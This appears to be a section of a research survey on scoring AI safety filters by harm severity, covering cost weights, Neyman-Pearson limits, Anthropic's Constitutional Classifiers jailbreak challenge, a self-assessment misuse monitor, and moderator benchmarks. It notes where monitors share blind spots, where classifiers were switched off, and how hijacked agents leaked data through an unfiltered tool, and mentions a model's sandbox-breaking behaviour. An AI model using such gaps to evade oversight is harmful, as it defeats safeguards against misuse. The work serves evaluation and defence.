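The simplest scheme gives every item in a category the same weight. The US government's hospital safety score, set out in AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025), combines ten types of complication this way. Each type's final weight is proportional to its harm weight multiplied by its volume weight. The harm weight is based on how often the complication leads to further harm and how bad patients consider that harm, and the volume weight is based on how common the complication is. Kidney injury requiring dialysis has the highest harm weight, 0.358, but is so rare that its final weight is only 0.051. Pressure ulcers do slightly less harm per case (0.308) but are five times as common, so their final weight is 0.219.

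A filter's total missed harm works the same way, since it is the sum of the harm from every miss. Rare harms therefore add little to the total unless their severity weight is very high. In the example, the ten extreme requests make up about 4% of all the harm at a weight of 5, and 85% at a weight of 1,000.

Category weights are crude, because a single category such as violence can include both a vague threat and instructions for an attack. An evaluator can instead weight each item. Elkan illustrates this with card fraud, where a missed fraud costs the bank the full payment. He supposes that refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing an honest one loses it $20 in goodwill, and approving an honest one earns it 2% of the payment. The bank should then refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but it should refuse a $10,000 payment if the chance is above about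 2%.

Weighting errors by harm requires a severity rating for each request. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses GPT-4o to rate the severity of each test item from 0 to 10. Minor, reversible harm scores 1 to 3, irreversible but non-lethal harm 4 to 6, and lethal or catastrophic harm 7 to 10. The rating is based on the request's consequences and ignores how well the request disguises its purpose, which keeps severity separate from difficulty.

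If an evaluator averages such ratings, as the benchmark's own measure of average harm severity does, a catastrophe can count for at most ten times as much as the mildest harm. If the minor, serious and extreme requests in the example fell into the three bands, no choice of ratings within the bands would make Filter B win. Even the steepest choice, 1, 6 and 10, gives 23 × 6 + 7 × 10 = 208, which is below 250. A ten-point scale may be fine for sorting requests by severity, but its numbers make poor weights.

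On a social media platform, harm also depends on how many people see a post. Facebook (2019) said it tracks the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, a 2025 paper on content moderation queues, similarly multiplies the probability that a post breaks the rules by its number of views. Neither measure includes severity, so a thousand views of a mild insult count the same as a thousand views of a call to violence.

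*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a moderation system that takes account of both. It gives each post an "integrity value":

(predicted future views + constant) × severity

The system aims to minimize the total. The constant ensures that a severe post still adds to the total when the system predicts that nobody will see it.

Multiplying by views makes sense when each view does a similar amount of harm, as with abuse or graphic images. It works less well for dangerous instructions, where one capable reader may be enough to cause the harm. Most conversations with an AI model have only one reader, so the number of people at risk has to go into the severity weight.

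### Expected harm from a model that sometimes refuses

When a language model refuses requests itself, the number of misses tells only part of the story, because two models can comply with the same request and produce very different answers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, score this as

expected harm = (1 − RR) × H

RR is the share of requests that produce no compliant answer, and H is the average severity of the answers the model gives, on a scale from 0 to 100. Multiplying H by (1 − RR) gives the average severity per request, with every refusal counted as zero. "Severity" here mainly means how complete and usable an answer is, which is narrower than how bad the consequences would be.

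Jin and colleagues applied the score to twelve commercial models. GPT-3.5-Turbo complied with every request and its answers had an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no answer to 10.5% of requests, but the answers it did give had an average severity of 77.1, for an expected harm of 69.0. The two models are almost the same by expected harm, although DeepSeek's would look safer if judged only by refusal rate and more dangerous if judged only by average severity.

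Two models with the same total score are equally dangerous only if harm rises in proportion to the score, a condition that Jin and colleagues state. If a half-complete recipe is useless and a complete one is deadly, a model that gives three answers scoring 100 is more dangerous than one that gives ten answers scoring 30, even though their totals are equal.

Expected harm also depends on how empty replies are scored. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected harm of the twelve models, 58.3, but it refused only 3.5% of requests in words. Another 19.5% received blank replies, probably because a separate filter had removed the answer. If the missing answers were as severe as the rest, its expected harm would be 73.0, which is worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The 58.3 figure reflects what users receive, while 73.0 is a better guide to what might happen if someone got past the filter.

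Severity added little to the overall ranking in this test. Average severity varied only between 69 and 78 across the models, so expected harm mostly followed the refusal rate. Severity should matter more when developers train models to give safer partial answers instead of flat refusals. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that this kind of training shifted responses from more severe to less severe categories of harm, both among all responses and among only the unsafe ones. A count of unsafe answers would miss any improvement among those that remained unsafe.

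### The result depends on the weights

The main objection to all of these scores is still that whoever chooses the weights can decide which system ranks first, and there is no way to tell from the test data which weights are right.

Supporters reply that unweighted scores contain weights too, as F1 and AUROC do. Ordinary recall weights minor, serious and extreme misses equally. With those weights, the left side of the condition above is 30, far short of 250, so Filter A wins because of a value judgment that hardly anyone would defend if they saw it written down. Equal weighting is widespread. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that the most common measure at two of the three was accuracy, which is 1 minus the error rate and also weights all errors equally.

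The reply is a good answer to the claim that unweighted scores are neutral, but it does much less to justify any particular set of weights. An evaluator who replaces weights of 1, 1 and 1 with 1, 10 and 1,000 still has to explain why they chose 1,000. Equal weights at least leave the evaluator nothing to adjust after seeing the results. An evaluator could get much the same protection by fixing the weights before the test and publishing the number of misses at each severity level, so that readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the score with their own.

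Severity-weighted scoring also makes a deeper assumption, that harms of different kinds can be added together, and publishing the counts doesn't address it. Under the steepest weights here, a filter that lets through one more extreme request can make up for it by catching 1,000 more minor ones. Raising the weight to a million would only raise the number of minor catches needed.

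## The case for separate severity tiers with fixed limits

Supporters of severity tiers avoid that trade by not adding the harms together. They sort harmful requests into bands such as minor, serious and extreme, fix the false-positive rate, and report recall for each band. They also set a firm requirement for the worst band and reject any filter that fails it, regardless of how many insults it catches.

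### Against a single total

Supporters of tiers argue that nobody can say, even roughly, how many insults are as bad as help with a mass-casualty weapon. Anthropic had a similar problem with its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that no solid real-world statistics exist for this risk and that the company couldn't estimate the expected damage with confidence. A harm-weighted score needs such an estimate, but a requirement to block nearly all requests for help with CBRN weapons needs only agreement that they are far worse than other harmful requests.

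Supporters of weighting can respond by giving extreme misses an enormous weight, but then the other harms have almost no effect on the total. With weights of 1, 10 and 1,000,000, Filter A misses 8,000,360 units of harm, and its eight extreme misses account for 8,000,000 of them. If it missed all 900 minor requests instead of 40, the total would rise by about 0.01%. The score is then effectively a count of extreme misses, and the evaluator could report that count instead.

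A firm requirement also suits auditors because it can be published before the test, and the filter then passes or fails. The auditor needs enough severe test cases, however. If a filter catches all n of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that its recall is above r once rⁿ is below 0.05. That takes 29 cases for a recall of 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. If the filter misses one case, the number needed for 95% recall rises from 59 to 93. These numbers assume that the test cases resemble what people will send, but attackers have good reason to send something different.

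### Neyman-Pearson classification

Statisticians have a formal version of this approach. It starts from the ordinary error rate, which in the notation used so far is

error rate = (1 − π)F + π(1 − R)

*Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) describes the overall error rate as a weighted sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate, with weights set by how common each class is. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate has a weight of 0.999 and the miss rate 0.001. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) points out that users' priorities may be quite different from these weights.

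Neyman-Pearson classification drops the sum. The user picks the error that matters more, caps it at a level α, and makes the other error as small as possible:

minimise 1 − R, subject to F ≤ α

An operator who cares more about misses can swap the two, capping the miss rate and minimising false blocks. The tier position uses both kinds of limit. If R_extreme is recall on extreme requests and r is the requirement, the operator's problem becomes

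maximise R, subject to F ≤ α and R_extreme ≥ r

With only the cap on false blocks, a result called the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the form of the best possible filter. Let f₁(x) be how likely request x is to appear among harmful requests, and f₀(x) how likely it is to appear among harmless ones. Under mild conditions, the best filter blocks x when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > k

The number k is the value that brings the false-positive rate to α. With two limits, there may be no available filter that meets both.

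The theory does not specify a value for α, so the user chooses it. In hypothesis testing, where the method began, the usual value is 0.05, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes as a longstanding convention. A filter set to this value could block almost 50,000 harmless requests in every million.

Keeping one error rate low can also leave the other very high. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with COMPAS, a data set on whether criminal defendants reoffend, and proposes letting the classifier leave some cases undecided. The classifier can then keep both error rates low among the cases it decides. AI developers already do something similar when they send a doubtful request to a second classifier or a weaker model. But a classifier can achieve low error rates by deciding very few cases, so an evaluator who allows undecided cases should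 report how many there are in each tier and what happens to them.

### Filters A and B under a requirement

Filters A and B each block 5,000 harmless requests in a million, so an evaluator can compare their recall directly.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---:|---:|
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Recall, minor | 95.6% | 67.8% |
| Recall, serious | 64.4% | 90.0% |
| Recall, extreme | 20.0% | 90.0% |

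Suppose the operator caps false blocks at 5,000 per million requests. With no other limit, the operator would choose Filter A because it has the higher overall recall. If the operator also requires 80% recall on extreme requests, only Filter B qualifies. Any requirement above 20% and up to 90% gives the same result, so two people who disagree about the exact figure can still agree on the filter. Above 90%, neither filter qualifies, so the operator has to improve a filter, accept more false blocks, lower the requirement or keep the service closed.

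Filter B wouldn't have passed a real audit either, because ten extreme cases are too few to establish a recall of 80% with 95% confidence, even if the filter catches all ten. That would take 14 catches with no misses.

### A high-priority tier in a misuse monitor

Anthropic has published something close to a tiered result for one of its misuse monitors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the system adds a short instruction right after Claude responds, and Claude then labels whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

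At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% includes the high-priority conversations, so if they were a tenth of the total, recall on the rest would be about 76%. The overall figure alone understates how well self-assessment catches high-priority conversations.

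However, the reference standard is another AI model, a stronger one with a prompt telling it what to look for. The percentages therefore measure agreement between two models, which may differ from the share of real misuse caught. Harmful conversations that both models miss don't appear in the figures. If the stronger classifier finds only 80% of the high-priority misuse, self-assessment's 94% of that is about 75% of the total, plus whatever it finds on its own. This test would count those extra finds as false positives. They may be important, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

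The two models may also share blind spots. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study from 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and notes that the trained model can't detect what the stronger one misses. "High priority" is also a ranking for human reviewers. It probably tracks severity, but it could reasonably reflect confidence and urgency too.

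A 1% false-positive rate would be high for a filter that refuses requests. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 13 out of every 14 flags would be wrong. Reviewers can tolerate that more easily than users can, particularly if they start with the high-priority flags. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background because it performed poorly as a live block, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. The 94% figure does not measure the share of determined attackers the method would stop.

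### Guarding one class of harm most heavily

Anthropic's strongest live filters cover a single tier. Sharma and colleagues introduced them in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. They trained input and output classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block, then invited 405 people to attack a prototype. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak (one strategy that works on most questions in a subject) that drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

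The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The later exchange classifier had a flag rate of 0.05%, which isn't quite the same measure, but refusals of harmless requests clearly fell.

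Anthropic reports that in a public challenge with eight chemical weapons questions, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. It estimates that those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The answers they obtained also tended to be worse than an unfiltered model's. Anthropic describes the unfiltered answers as consistently more detailed, although they scored slightly lower on one question (4.4 against 4.8).

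Hours of skilled effort needed to find a method that keeps working would summarize this challenge better than recall, the share of harmful requests blocked. Anthropic expects that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so a single miss does limited harm compared with a method that keeps working. This argument is weakest in assuming that attackers need sustained help. Anthropic acknowledges that a short exchange might be enough for some attackers, and that its protection is weaker in that case.

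Anthropic activated these protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). They are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Besides the scale of the harm, the safeguards report gives practical reasons for this narrow focus. Universal jailbreaks were then easy to find for most AI models, and Anthropic considered them by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse. A filter that covers few subjects also gives fewer people a reason to look for jailbreaks, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption.

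Anthropic reported how much the filters blocked on each test set separately.

| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---:|
| WMDP, public questions that stand in for weapons knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a virology test | 72.3% |
| Questions from an internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, in about 10,000 jailbreak versions | 99.7% |

WMDP and VCT deliberately leave out the most dangerous material, so Anthropic did not expect to block every question in either. Pooling the four results would hide the difference between questions near the edge of the policy and questions at its centre. However, 10,000 versions of 25 questions provide much less evidence about new questions than 10,000 different questions would.

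The figures also cover only traffic that passes through the filters. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. An auditor who tested only the classifiers would have missed this.

### A standard that delays a release

The safeguards report is detailed but sets no minimum recall. Anthropic interpreted its own standard as a duty to identify the most likely routes to a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It said it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. An outsider could in principle check this forecast, but Anthropic didn't promise to withdraw the model if the forecast proved wrong.

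Anthropic came closer to enforcing a limit in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company was pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, as one step to slow the development of AI. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

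Three weeks earlier, Pogorelec (2026) had reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic considered its safeguards just as strong. This is consistent if the standard rises with the model's abilities. A filter that misses 5% of dangerous requests allows more harm when the model gives better answers, so a requirement that specified only recall would need revising with each new model.

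The hold shows that a developer will accept a commercial cost to meet a requirement for its filters. It is much weaker evidence that such requirements can be audited, because Anthropic both sets the standard and decides when the standard has been met. Outside researchers have little means of checking. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a study of misuse filters, notes that its researchers had no access to frontier companies' monitoring systems.

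*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, sketches a procedure that is easier to check. A hypothetical developer hires people to attack its safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to evade them, and uses that estimate in a model of how much the AI would help someone do harm. An auditor could dispute each step. But the final step requires a numerical estimate of risk, which Anthropic said in 2025 it couldn't provide with confidence.

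### The weights inside the limits

Tiers still require someone to compare harms, because someone has to decide where the boundaries go, and all harms within a tier are then treated alike. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Taken literally, this equates one death with roughly $100 million of damage. It also puts an attack that kills 5,000 people in the same class as one that kills 5 million. A filter could meet a requirement to catch 90% of this class even if the cases it missed were mostly the worst ones. The evaluator could split the class further, but every new tier needs its own test cases, and with enough tiers the evaluator would be rating each harm individually.

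A firm limit also implies a very large weight on extreme misses near that limit. A hypothetical Filter C catches every minor and serious request and 8 of the 10 extreme ones, with the same 5,000 false blocks. Under a 90% requirement for extreme requests, Filter C fails and Filter B passes. Choosing Filter B means accepting 290 more minor misses and 9 more serious ones to avoid one extreme miss. If a serious miss counts as 10 minor ones, this makes sense only if an extreme miss counts as more than 380 minor ones. Many people might agree with that, but the requirement would still favour Filter B if it caught no minor or serious requests, so the implied weight has no upper limit. Once a filter has met the requirement, the extra weight disappears, and a tenth extreme catch adds no more to overall recall than one more caught insult.

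The jump is especially hard to justify when the evaluator has only ten cases, because 8 catches and 9 are statistically indistinguishable. Supporters of tiers can reply that bridges and medicines must also meet fixed limits, and that everyone understands that results near a limit are arbitrary. That reply is fair, provided the evaluator publishes the full table so operators can see what Filter C offers.

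The cap on false blocks sets a price too. Elkan's rule for a single request, rewritten in the form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, blocks when f₁(x)/f₀(x) is greater than (1 − π)C_block / (πC_miss). A filter that uses a cutoff of k therefore behaves as if

C_miss / C_block = (1 − π) / (πk)

Suppose the cap leads to a cutoff of 50, and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. The operator is then treating a miss as about as bad as 20 false blocks. If harmful requests become ten times as common, the cutoff stays at 50, because it depends only on the cap and on how the two kinds of request differ, but a miss now counts as only about 2 false blocks. An operator who keeps the cap fixed through a wave of attacks is in effect treating each missed attack as a tenth as bad as before, which almost no operator would intend.

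In practice, operators move their limits when the stakes change. Anthropic deliberately accepted more false blocks for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In its 2025 safeguards report, the company also rejected a requirement that its filters be 100% effective, partly because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits. To reach that judgment, it had to weigh blocked research against the risk of a weapon without a number for either.

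Separate tiers are therefore easier to defend as a way to report results than as a way to avoid value judgments. An operator can also combine them with weights by first excluding every filter that fails the extreme tier, then ranking the rest by harm-weighted misses in the lower tiers. Insults and mass-casualty weapons would never be added together, and the weights would only have to compare harms that people have some experience comparing.

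## Whether weighting changes which system looks best

Severity weights matter most when they change which filter an operator should choose. They did so for the invented Filters A and B, because one was good at catching minor harm and the other at catching extreme harm. Real filters may not have such opposite strengths. If the filter that catches the most insults also catches the most requests for weapons, it will score best under any sensible set of weights, and the operator could have chosen it by counting errors.

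### Weighting mistakes by how clear-cut the case is

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, compared weighted and unweighted scores on text, images and health records. They give each item i a number Δᵢ. Its sign shows which decision is right, and its size shows how much a mistake costs. Their score, normalized excess cost (NEC), is the cost of a classifier's mistakes as a share of the cost of getting everything wrong:

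NEC = Σ |Δᵢ| × 1[item i is wrong] / Σ |Δᵢ|

The term 1[item i is wrong] equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If every item has the same cost, NEC is the ordinary error rate.

One of the data sets, Jigsaw, consists of 1.8 million online comments that several annotators had judged toxic or not. The costs come from their votes:

Δᵢ = log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

If ten annotators all call a comment toxic, a mistake on it has a weight of log 11, or about 2.4. If they split six to four, the weight is log(7/5), or about 0.34, so a mistake on the unanimous comment counts about seven times as much. For a data set on high blood pressure, the weight is the distance between a patient's reading and the threshold of 130, so misclassifying a patient at 150 has a weight of 20 and misclassifying one at 132 has a weight of 2.

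A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an error rate of 5.3% on Jigsaw but an NEC of only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators had disagreed about. The relative gap was smaller elsewhere. For blood pressure, for example, the error rate was 21.7% and the NEC was 14.8%.

Weighting hardly changed the ranking of methods. The rank correlation between NEC and the error rate was about 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. But the choice of score mattered in at least one case. On Jigsaw, RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, made 11% fewer errors than the word-frequency classifier, but its NEC was practically the same (1.78% against 1.76%). Someone choosing by NEC would therefore have no reason to pay for the larger model, despite its lower error rate.

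NEC also had almost no correlation (0.02) on the same data with F2, a version of Fβ that favours recall. Kang and Mussmann explain that toxic comments are a minority in Jigsaw and tend to be the ones annotators disagree about. F2 rewards a classifier for catching these comments, while NEC gives little weight to errors on them. So whether weighting changes the ranking depends partly on which unweighted score it replaces.

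Kang and Mussmann also gave costly examples more weight in training, with inconsistent results. This cut NEC from 4.16% to 3.55% on photographs of injured turkeys, raised it from 10.39% to 11.08% on photographs of plants, and made little difference on Jigsaw and blood pressure. It helped more on artificial data whose costs were easy to predict from the inputs, and it may only work under that condition. A developer who adopts a weighted score can't assume that training with the same weights will improve that score.

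These weights measure how clear-cut a case is, not how harmful it is. A crude insult that everyone recognises gets a high weight, while a request for help with a pathogen, disguised as vaccine research, might split the annotators and get almost no weight. Using NEC as a safety score would therefore discount the misses that worry AI developers most. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that they assume errors matter more when annotators agree, and they warn that giving ambiguous cases little weight could excuse poor performance on content that affects groups with few annotators.

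The high correlation is therefore weak evidence about harm weights. It shows that one kind of weighting, with a fairly narrow range, did not change the ranking of some classifiers. Harm weights could span a factor of a thousand or more and could be highest on the items where NEC is lowest.

### Existing moderators at four levels of severity

A better test needs severity labels. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) has a severity rubric for each of 11 topics, including weapons, self-harm, privacy invasion and profanity. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 depend on seven features of a model's answer, such as whether it discusses a harmful act or explains how to do it, and whether it targets one person or a group. For privacy invasion, discussion is level 1, general instructions level 2, detailed instructions level 3, and instructions someone could act on immediately level 4.

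Yin and colleagues tested seven moderation models, including their own, on 988 harmful answers whose severity levels people had checked. Of these, 128 were at level 1, 302 at level 2, 299 at level 3 and 259 at level 4. The table gives the percentage of answers each model detected at each level. The last column gives severity-weighted recall, calculated from those rates with weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for levels 1 to 4.

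| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall | Weighted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 79.4 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 68.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 76.5 | 93.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 75.5 | 93.9 |
| MD-Judge | 17.2 | 62.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 72.3 | 90.1 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 58.6 | 75.2 |
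| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5 | 39.7 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 52.3 | 66.1 |

Every model missed most of the mildest answers. Some of these misses are disagreements about policy. Yin and colleagues left level 1 answers out of BingoGuard's own safe-or-unsafe training because including them hurt its results on other benchmarks, which may count such answers as safe. Detection improved greatly up to level 3 and then stalled. WildGuard and both versions of Llama Guard caught a smaller share at level 4 than at level 3.

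The steep weights raise every score but change only one pair of positions, GPT-4o and ShieldGemma. Other weights would do no more, as a rearrangement of the total harm missed shows. Let M_k be the number of misses at level k or above, and w_k the weight for level k. Then

total harm missed = w₁M₁ + (w₂ − w₁)M₂ + (w₃ − w₂)M₃ + (w₄ − w₃)M₄

If the weights never fall as severity rises, none of the brackets is negative. A filter with fewer misses at level 4, at levels 3 and 4 together, at levels 2 to 4 together, and overall must then have the lower total under any such weights. In this table, that determines the order of every pair except GPT-4o and ShieldGemma. Those two were nearly tied before weighting, and at level 4 they differ by only two or three answers out of 259, which could easily be due to chance.

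This is the most direct evidence that weighting may not matter much, since the models that catch more mild harm mostly also catch more severe harm. But the comparison has two large gaps. All 988 answers are harmful, so a model that flagged everything would come first, and the detection rates don't show how many harmless answers each model would block. The severity levels are also relative to each topic, so the worst profanity gets the same weight as the worst weapons instructions. A moderator that was excellent on profanity and poor on weapons could therefore score well under any weights that depend only on the level.

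Yin and colleagues also found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to severity. Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard assigned harmful answers at every severity level an average probability above 90% of being unsafe. An operator therefore can't reliably block only severe content by raising the threshold on such a model.

### Strict and loose definitions of harm

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when operators set different thresholds for harmful content. Their benchmark, FlexBench, contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers that annotators, helped by a language model, sorted into five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict setting counts every tier above benign as harmful, the moderate setting counts moderate and above, and the loose setting counts only high and extreme.

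The researchers used separate data to adjust each open moderator's threshold for each setting, and gave closed models such as GPT-5 written instructions for the setting. These are the F1 scores on prompts, in percent.

| Moderator | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
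| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |

Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard model, ranks first under the strict setting but fourth under the loose one, while GPT-5 rises from fifth to second. An operator who uses a strict benchmark to pick a moderator for a permissive platform could easily pick the wrong one.

The 19.2% fall that Ding and colleagues report for Qwen3Guard is relative to its strict score and amounts to 16 percentage points. Much of the fall may occur because F1 depends on the share of items that are harmful. Half the items are benign and the other four tiers are equal in size, so the share counted as harmful falls from 50% under the strict setting to 25% under the loose one. If a filter had a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 17% under both settings, its F1 would still fall from 83% to 71%. Some of the changes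 in ranking may have the same cause.

Llama Guard 3's strict F1 score was 66.67% on both prompts and answers, the same as a filter that flags everything would get when half the items are harmful. WildGuard also matched the flag-everything score on answers under two of the three settings. Tuning the threshold for F1 probably pushed both models into flagging everything, which no operator would want.

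The settings also differ from severity weights. A harm-weighted score gives a filter a little credit for catching a low-severity prompt, while the loose setting counts that catch as a false block. FlexBench therefore shows that the definition of harm can change the ranking, but not whether weights would change it once people agree on the definition.

Ding and colleagues' moderator, FlexGuard, gives a score from 0 to 100 that is meant to track severity, so an operator can make it more permissive by raising the cutoff from 20 to 40 or 60. They first trained it on scores that a language model assigned using a severity rubric, adjusted to fit existing safe and unsafe labels, and then rewarded it for predicting those scores accurately. With tuned thresholds, its F1 on prompts was 84.0%, 83.1% and 78.3% under the three settings, higher than any other moderator in the table. FlexGuard had an advantage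 because the same team designed the benchmark. If the result holds up elsewhere, operators with very different policies could choose the same moderator.

### Guard models and general models on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026), a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, compared six general language models and four guard models on the same test items. The items came from seven public benchmarks, about 200 from each, and roughly half were harmful. The general models flagged an average of 32.9% of harmless items, and all four guards flagged fewer. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were on subjects outside that policy.

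Hu then asked which general model would be cheapest to run, using

cost = (1 − π)F + πλ(1 − R)

where π is the base rate, F the false-positive rate, R the recall and λ the number of false blocks that count as much as one miss. Hu tried five base rates from 1% to 50% and values of 1, 5 and 10 for λ. The cheapest model changed. At a base rate of 5%, OLMo-2-7B was cheapest when λ was 1, and Qwen2.5-32B when it was 5 or 10. By F1, OLMo was second from last of the six.

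However, OLMo's wins don't mean much. It flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. At a base rate of 1% with λ at 1, its expected loss is 0.102 per item, compared with 0.010 for no filter. Having no filter also gives a lower loss in the other four combinations where OLMo wins. Hu also tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but left it out of this comparison. It beats OLMo on both kinds of error, with 5.7% false positives and 24.9% misses.

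With gpt-4.1-mini and the option of no filter added to the comparison, gpt-4.1-mini is best in 6 of the 15 combinations, Qwen in 5, no filter in 3 and Google's Gemma-2-9B in 1. The best choice still depends on the weight. At a base rate of 10%, for instance, gpt-4.1-mini is best when λ is 5 and Qwen when λ is 10.

The ranking does reverse, but λ weights every miss equally, so a missed insult still counts as much as a missed bomb recipe.

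Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) found a similar reversal in *How do you feel?*, using weights from a survey of social media users. They compared three hate-speech classifiers, each of which could pass uncertain posts to human moderators. Two were 85.3% accurate on familiar data and the third was 84.5% accurate, but the third had the highest total value when only mistakes and delays counted. The reversal disappeared when correct decisions also earned credit. These weights, too, differed only by type of error.

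### Scores that do use severity

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that two models switched order under a score that includes severity. Dimino and colleagues attacked nine language models with prompts about financial misconduct. After five rounds, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest attack success rate, 80.1% against 95.9% for Nemotron-3-Nano, but Nemotron had the slightly better risk-adjusted score (−0.266 against −0.271, where higher is better). That score also gives credit for safe alternative answers and deducts points when the judges disagree. The paper doesn't separate these effects, so severity may have had little to do with the reversal.

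Severity grading can also reveal harm that a simple count misses. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded the actions of hijacked AI agents on a seven-level scale, based on whether the action was reversible, affected another party or gave the agent more privileges. One defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let an agent leak information to another party through a tool that the defence didn't filter. Weighting the original score could not have corrected it, because the leak had not been counted as an error.

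The labels can change a ranking even before anyone applies weights. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging whether an output is harmful, using the same outputs from two models. In one comparison, the choice of judge and cutoff changed which model looked more robust.

Two other related studies can't show whether weighting changes which system looks best. Wu and colleagues chose their medical weights to keep the ranking stable. Mathur, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Harm-Asymmetric Selective Moderation*, propose an Expected Harm Score for cyberbullying filters. It adds up the errors that reach users without human review, weighted 3, 2 or 1 by severity, and divides by the number of posts. They report that stricter thresholds for severe categories cut the score by 61.2%, but also sent 41.3% of posts to human reviewers, compared with 12.6% under the single threshold.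 With equal amounts of review, the score fell by 12.6%.

Their test of different weights also gives an impossible result. Their policy scores 0.0184 under all three sets of weights (1/1/1, 3/2/1 and 5/2/1), but its remaining errors include sexual harassment, which is in the middle tier, and one case of cyberstalking, which is in the top tier. Raising the weights on those tiers has to raise the score.

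### A test that could settle the question

Apart from the near-tie between GPT-4o and ShieldGemma, none of these studies shows one safety filter overtaking another because of severity weights alone, but none rules it out for the cases that matter most. BingoGuard's results suggest a reversal is unlikely among general-purpose moderators when severity means how detailed and actionable an answer is. They are much weaker evidence about filters that specialise in different subjects, or about attackers who disguise their worst requests.

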